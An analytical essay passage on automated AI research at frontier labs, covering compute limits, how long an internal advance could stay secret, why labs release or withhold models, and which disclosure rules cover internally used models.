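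speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

If agents do half of the research process 10 times as fast, the whole process goes only 1.8 times as fast, and it can't go more than twice as fast however quickly the agents do their half. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as others ease. Its records from August 2026 show that chips were scarce. After new security rules restricted work on Astra-class models, the chips allocated to those models fell by 59.2% within a week. Other projects took up about 85% of the freed chips, so researchers evidently had plenty of experiments waiting.

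Automated research can loosen this limit somewhat, because a more efficient training method reduces the compute that each later experiment needs. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic, however, expects compute to set the pace eventually. According to The Decoder, in Anthropic's scenario of full self-improvement, where AI systems design their successors, the speed of progress depends only on compute. The limit also applies to followers and restricts those with fewer chips more, so it would slow the whole field without necessarily closing the gap between leader and followers.

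Diminishing returns could help followers more. Researchers usually find the easy improvements first, so each further doubling of efficiency takes more effort. Bostrom would call this rising recalcitrance. At sixfold a year, efficiency doubles about every 4.6 months. Suppose each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, but better agents make research 1.2 times as fast each time. The next doubling then takes 1.5/1.2 = 1.25 times as long, or 5.8 months, and the one after that takes 7.3. The leader slows down, and a follower that still has easier improvements to make gains on it. If instead each doubling takes 1.2 times as much research and agents make research 1.5 times as fast, each doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the one before, so the next two take 3.7 and 3.0 months.

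METR's results suggest that the second effect was the stronger one at Anthropic in 2026, at least on well-defined tasks. But the results cover less than a year of strong AI assistance, and METR thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. A lab whose agents have just become useful may also be clearing a backlog of improvements that its staff never had time for, which would look like acceleration until the backlog ran out.

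Rivals have automated researchers too. OpenAI and Anthropic both use their own, and other labs can rent their models. In August 2026 the Chinese company Xianyuan Technology (衔远科技) and Tsinghua University released a 35-billion-parameter model for AI research that anyone can download. An undergraduate and a doctoral student led the project, according to 新浪网's *谷歌Jeff Dean离职创业押注AI自动研究，清华系团队开源35B AI4AI模型* (2026). Such a model is not as capable as a leading lab's agents, but it shows that followers' speed *f* will rise along with *s*.

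How much the leader gains then depends on how much better its agents are. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) made a first measurement by randomly assigning people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and giving each person eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. If that held for research in general, a lab that kept Fable 5 to itself while its rivals used Opus 4.6 would widen its lead quickly. But this was a small trial of one well-defined task, and people spend only part of their time on such work. The result does suggest that access to the newest agents helps a follower far more than it did in 2024, when o1 could do little research on its own. If the leader stops selling access, followers lose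 a research tool as well as a source of training data.

Even if every lab keeps its work secret, several may make the same discoveries. Their models were trained on largely the same papers and websites, and may suggest similar experiments for similar problems. Sol's best method in Epoch AI's test drew on earlier published ideas, which any competitor's model could also combine. In the cryptography findings, two companies' unreleased models separately reached results of the same kind. If most of a lab's small improvements come from such ideas, rivals with comparable models and enough chips will find many of them within months.

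Labs whose models make similar suggestions will reach the same result only if they can test those suggestions equally well. A model can propose hundreds of plausible changes to a training run, and the hard part is finding out which ones work on a very large model. The leader learns this from its own experiments and can train its next agents on the records, including the failures. DeepSeek had o1's scores to aim for, but a lab trying to match an unannounced advance would have the same list of suggestions as the leader and no indication of which one to test in its largest run.

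## How long an internal advance could stay unknown

Manufacturers have long kept valuable processes secret, and economists have asked research managers at these firms how quickly rivals find out. The managers' answers give a rough benchmark for how long an AI lab could keep an advance secret.

### Leaks in other industries

The economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms for a study published in 1985. On average, rivals learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They learned in detail what it was and how it worked within about a year. According to *Information Leakage, Imitation, and the Patent System* (Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen, 2021), the one-year period starts later, once the firm has developed the product. Rivals could therefore hear of a long project before it had produced anything.

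Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen used a 2014 survey in which firms in Flanders answered similar questions. Of 423 firms that did research, 65% said that important research decisions had leaked to competitors. Only 82 firms estimated how long the leaks took, and their average was about 15 months, close to Mansfield's figure despite three decades of faster communication. Eight said less than six months and 25 said 18 months or more. Firms found the timing question difficult, and they could report only the leaks they had noticed. The average also leaves out secrets that never leaked, so a typical secret may last longer than 15 months.

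A rival that has heard of an advance still has to reproduce it. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* covers 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. Imitators needed, on average, about 70% of the innovator's time and 65% of its cost. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original work, often because the innovator had practical know-how that its patents did not reveal. DeepSeek's 130 days were 37% to 45% of the time OpenAI took to get from its first strong results to o1-preview. That is quick compared with Mansfield's average, but the comparison leaves out both companies' earlier work.

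An internal-only advance resembles a new manufacturing process more than a new product, because customers never handle it. Two large American surveys compared how well firms could protect new processes and new products. *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) had 650 research managers in 130 lines of business rate each form of protection from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) surveyed 1,478 research labs in 1994 and asked what share of their recent innovations each form had effectively protected.

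| Protection | Levin and colleagues: processes | Levin and colleagues: products | Cohen and colleagues: processes | Cohen and colleagues: products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 4.31 | 3.57 | 50.6% | 51.0% |
| Being first | 5.11 | 5.41 | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Patents | 3.52 | 4.33 | 23.3% | 34.8% |

In the earlier survey, secrecy protected processes better than products. Levin and colleagues point out that a firm wants to advertise a new product and get it to customers, which lets competitors examine it. The managers they surveyed also thought that taking a product apart revealed more about the product (4.83) than about the process used to make it (4.07).

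The difference had disappeared by 1994. Cohen and colleagues compared 33 industries that appeared in both surveys, using only the large firms from their own survey. Secrecy was among the two most effective protections for products in none of these industries in the first survey, but in 24 of them in the second. They could not explain the change, but they suggest that firms may rely on secrecy until a product goes on sale and on other protections afterwards, so a manager could count secrecy as effective for a product that competitors later took apart. Neither survey measured how long a secret lasted.

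These results carry over to AI only loosely. Manufacturing moves more slowly. In 84 of 129 lines of business, the typical answer was that a competitor would need one to three years to duplicate a major unpatented process, and the typical answer was less than a year in only 22. AI researchers also change employers easily, since California law voids most agreements not to work for a competitor, though it still protects trade secrets. But an AI lab can change its training code without anyone outside noticing, while a chemical company has to build a plant and buy equipment from suppliers who may also serve its rivals.

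The few known cases in AI vary widely. The press reported Q* within two months of the results that convinced Noam Brown, and published the first good clue to the method about eight months later. Both leaks came sooner than Mansfield's averages, but the first came during a public fight over who should run OpenAI. Anthropic kept a model secret for longer. According to Stix and colleagues, an employee told a journalist in 2023 that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

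### How word gets out of an AI lab

A researcher who changes jobs can take the method along. Jerry Tworek, who helped lead OpenAI's work on reasoning models, left in January 2026 and founded a company called Core Automation. He said he wanted to explore research that was hard to do at OpenAI, so he may be pursuing different ideas rather than copying. But he still knows which approaches worked at OpenAI and which failed, and companies rarely publish the ones that failed.

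On average, managers in the 1987 survey rated hiring a rival's researchers about 4 out of 7 as a way to learn its technology. But in a group of 43 lines of business, it scored 5.1, the highest of any way to learn about a process. AI probably belongs in that group, because much of a training method is code and experience, and there is little equipment to inspect. Still, Brown's story of the employee who left OpenAI suggests that a new hire's knowledge of a project may not be enough to make the new employer act. A researcher who leaves to start a company must instead convince investors to pay for the chips.

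The risk of a leak depends heavily on how many people understand the method. Suppose each of them independently has a 5% chance per year of taking it to a rival.

| People who know the method | Chance that none takes it to a rival within a year |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 5 | 77% |

Colleagues often leave together, so the chances of keeping the secret are somewhat higher than those in the table. Automation could shrink research teams and so move a lab from the top row towards the bottom one.

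Outside contractors are another source of leaks. Flemish firms with more consultants working on their research were more likely to report that their decisions had leaked. AI labs buy training problems and human ratings from suppliers that may also serve their competitors. A supplier can see what kinds of tasks a lab wants to train on, which suggests the lab's research direction, but it does not see the training method.

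Press leaks mostly give rivals claims they cannot test, as the early Q* stories did. But a reporter with technical sources can also learn part of the method, as Reuters did with Strawberry.

Companies also reveal their progress on purpose, as OpenAI did with its Olympiad result. Anthropic said that its staff were, on average, four times as productive with Mythos Preview, a figure quoted in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026). In an October 2026 securities filing, it told investors that Claude had written over 90% of its code contributions the month before. Rivals can trust a filing more than a boast, because misleading investors is illegal. Both kinds of statement suggest that automated research is worth paying for, but they don't explain how to organise it.

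If a lab sells a model trained with a secret method, rivals may also notice that something has improved. A run of unusually good or cheap models would suggest a new method without revealing it. But this evidence is hard to interpret. IFP reports that Anthropic's own tests suggested its Mythos models had put AI progress on a faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

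Theft can give a rival the method, the model or both. Delaney and Acharya write that in 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models.

News that a large project exists will therefore probably get out within months, but a convincing account of how it works could take a year or more to leak. If a rival took Mansfield's 12 to 18 months to learn that an idea works, then six months to build a model, as in the middle case for o1, it would catch up after 18 to 24 months. That middle case came to only 11 months because it assumed a rival would try the idea unprompted. For an advance as close to published work as o1, independent discovery would probably end the lead before a leak did. Leaks would matter more for an idea that nobody outside the lab was likely to try.

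### Why labs release and why they hold back

A lab can also end its own secrecy by releasing the model, and it has reasons to do so. Sales pay for chips. A successful product also helps the company persuade investors that it is ahead, and attracts researchers who want to work on the best models.

Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, announced "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning an AI far more capable than people. Stix and colleagues infer that the company would keep every earlier system internal. By November 2025 it had raised about $3 billion without a product, so investors will sometimes fund a famous researcher's plans alone.

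That month, however, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the plan might change, though he still saw a benefit in staying out of the daily competition between AI companies. Superintelligence might take a long time to build, and he had come to think it more important for people to see powerful AI in use before then. The second reason would apply even to a company with unlimited money.

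A lab may hold a model back for several reasons. Chips that serve customers are not available for research, and a model that speeds up research would also help any competitor that bought access to it. Google, for example, reserves a coding assistant trained on its own data for its engineers, according to Delaney and Acharya. A lab may also fear misuse. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, which imitates people's voices, in late 2022 but did not make it public until early 2024. Outsiders often cannot tell which reason was decisive, because a lab that withholds a model for safety also gets the research advantage.

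On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. To address research advantage, he wrote, the company would also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model for research to make AI more capable.

The pause on releases could widen a hidden lead, since Anthropic's staff could use new models that most rivals could not. The 14-day wait reduces that lead only slightly. If Anthropic replaced its best model every three months, the wait would take up about 15% of each model's time as its best research tool. Competitors also learned from the announcement that Anthropic's public models might no longer reflect its progress. They can respond by selling comparable models, and the longer the pause lasts, the more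 customers Anthropic risks losing to them.

### What labs must disclose

Most rules on advanced AI apply when a company releases a model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examined how rules passed or proposed in 2025 treat models that a company uses internally. In June 2026, an American executive order added a voluntary framework for government access to the most advanced models.

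| Rule | What developers report about internal models | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | How they assess catastrophic risks from internal use | The public |
| California's SB 53 | Quarterly summaries of those assessments; serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days | State officials |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with incidents reported within 72 hours | The public and state officials, as in California |
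| EU code of practice | A general description of safety processes; serious incidents | European regulators |
| US framework of 2026 | Nothing specific to internal use; access to top models up to 30 days before release | The US government |

The two state laws, which cover large developers, go furthest. They require a risk assessment before a developer uses a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines "extensively". The quarterly reports are summaries, and officials have no independent way to check them. The European code asks for a detailed report on a model's abilities only when the developer puts the model on the market. A developer may also have to reassess a covered model when it gains new tools or computing power, but the developer decides whether the change is large enough to matter.

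The American framework is tied to release, so a lab that never plans a release could avoid it. Outsiders know little about how the framework works in practice. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to disclose details.

A federal bill introduced in September 2025 would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model. But officials would first need to know which company to ask, and they would have little reason to ask one that sells nothing. New York partly addresses this by requiring large developers to register every two years, though they do not have to list their internal models.

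These rules all address danger rather than competitive position. A training method that halves costs poses no obvious catastrophic risk, and nothing in Kwon and Casper's account suggests that a lab would have to disclose it. A lab could therefore comply fully and still hide a large research lead.

### Telling the public without telling rivals

People outside the labs have good reason to want to know about such a lead. IFP warns that a growing gap between a company's internal models and publicly available ones could concentrate economic power in that company, or give it a large advantage in cyber operations or persuasion. But rivals would also learn from a public report of the gap that the advance is possible.

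As a compromise, Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish general summaries and give sensitive details to regulators or to auditors bound by confidentiality agreements. The disclosures would include scores on tests of AI research ability, the share of internal computing power that goes to internal models, how long those models work without human direction, and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Charnock and colleagues accept that some of this could alert competitors to a new training run or push them to speed up their own automated research, but they think summaries and short delays can mostly deal with the problem.

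A summary hides the details of a method better than it hides the fact that the method works. OpenAI's Olympiad announcement was little more than a summary, and DeepSeek matched the score 131 days later. If a lab with no matching product published a high score on a research test, it would give competitors the same kind of proof. Delaying disclosure helps the lab, but only by keeping the public uninformed. If a lead lasts four to seven months, roughly the gap AISI measured between open and closed models, a three-month delay hides it for 43% to 75% of that time.

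The proposed disclosures also differ in how much they would help a rival. Test scores and computing shares reveal much more about a lab's progress than the amount of human review does, but the review figures would still show the public whether people are checking what the AI systems do. A lab could let the public judge its caution without revealing the size of its lead by publishing the review figures immediately and giving the test scores to regulators first.

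Delaney and Acharya favour telling the government more while shielding the information from rivals. They suggest that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests advanced models, examine them earlier in development. Officials could then help companies protect dangerous models and give defenders time to prepare. METR's study of Anthropic was a private version of this arrangement. METR saw evidence that Anthropic removed from the public report, so the report's readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see.

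Confidential reporting has other weaknesses. The government may lack the staff to understand the reports it receives. IFP calls policymakers poorly equipped to measure these changes and recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI. Officials could also leak the reports or hackers could steal them, and the risk grows with each additional reader and copy. California's officials may pass reports on to the legislature, the governor and the federal government.

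The more basic objection is that if only a company and a few officials know about a large lead, nobody else can challenge how they use the power it gives them. The officials may want to keep the lead secret so that their country benefits. IFP therefore has a point in asking companies to publish information on trends in automated research, even though this would help competitors. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. IFP argues that judging claims about such automation properly takes more than open letters and companies' private studies.

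Until officials can check what companies tell them, they depend on employees to report when a summary is false or incomplete. SB 53 protects employees who do so only if they are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who knew that the company had a large undisclosed research lead might not be protected.
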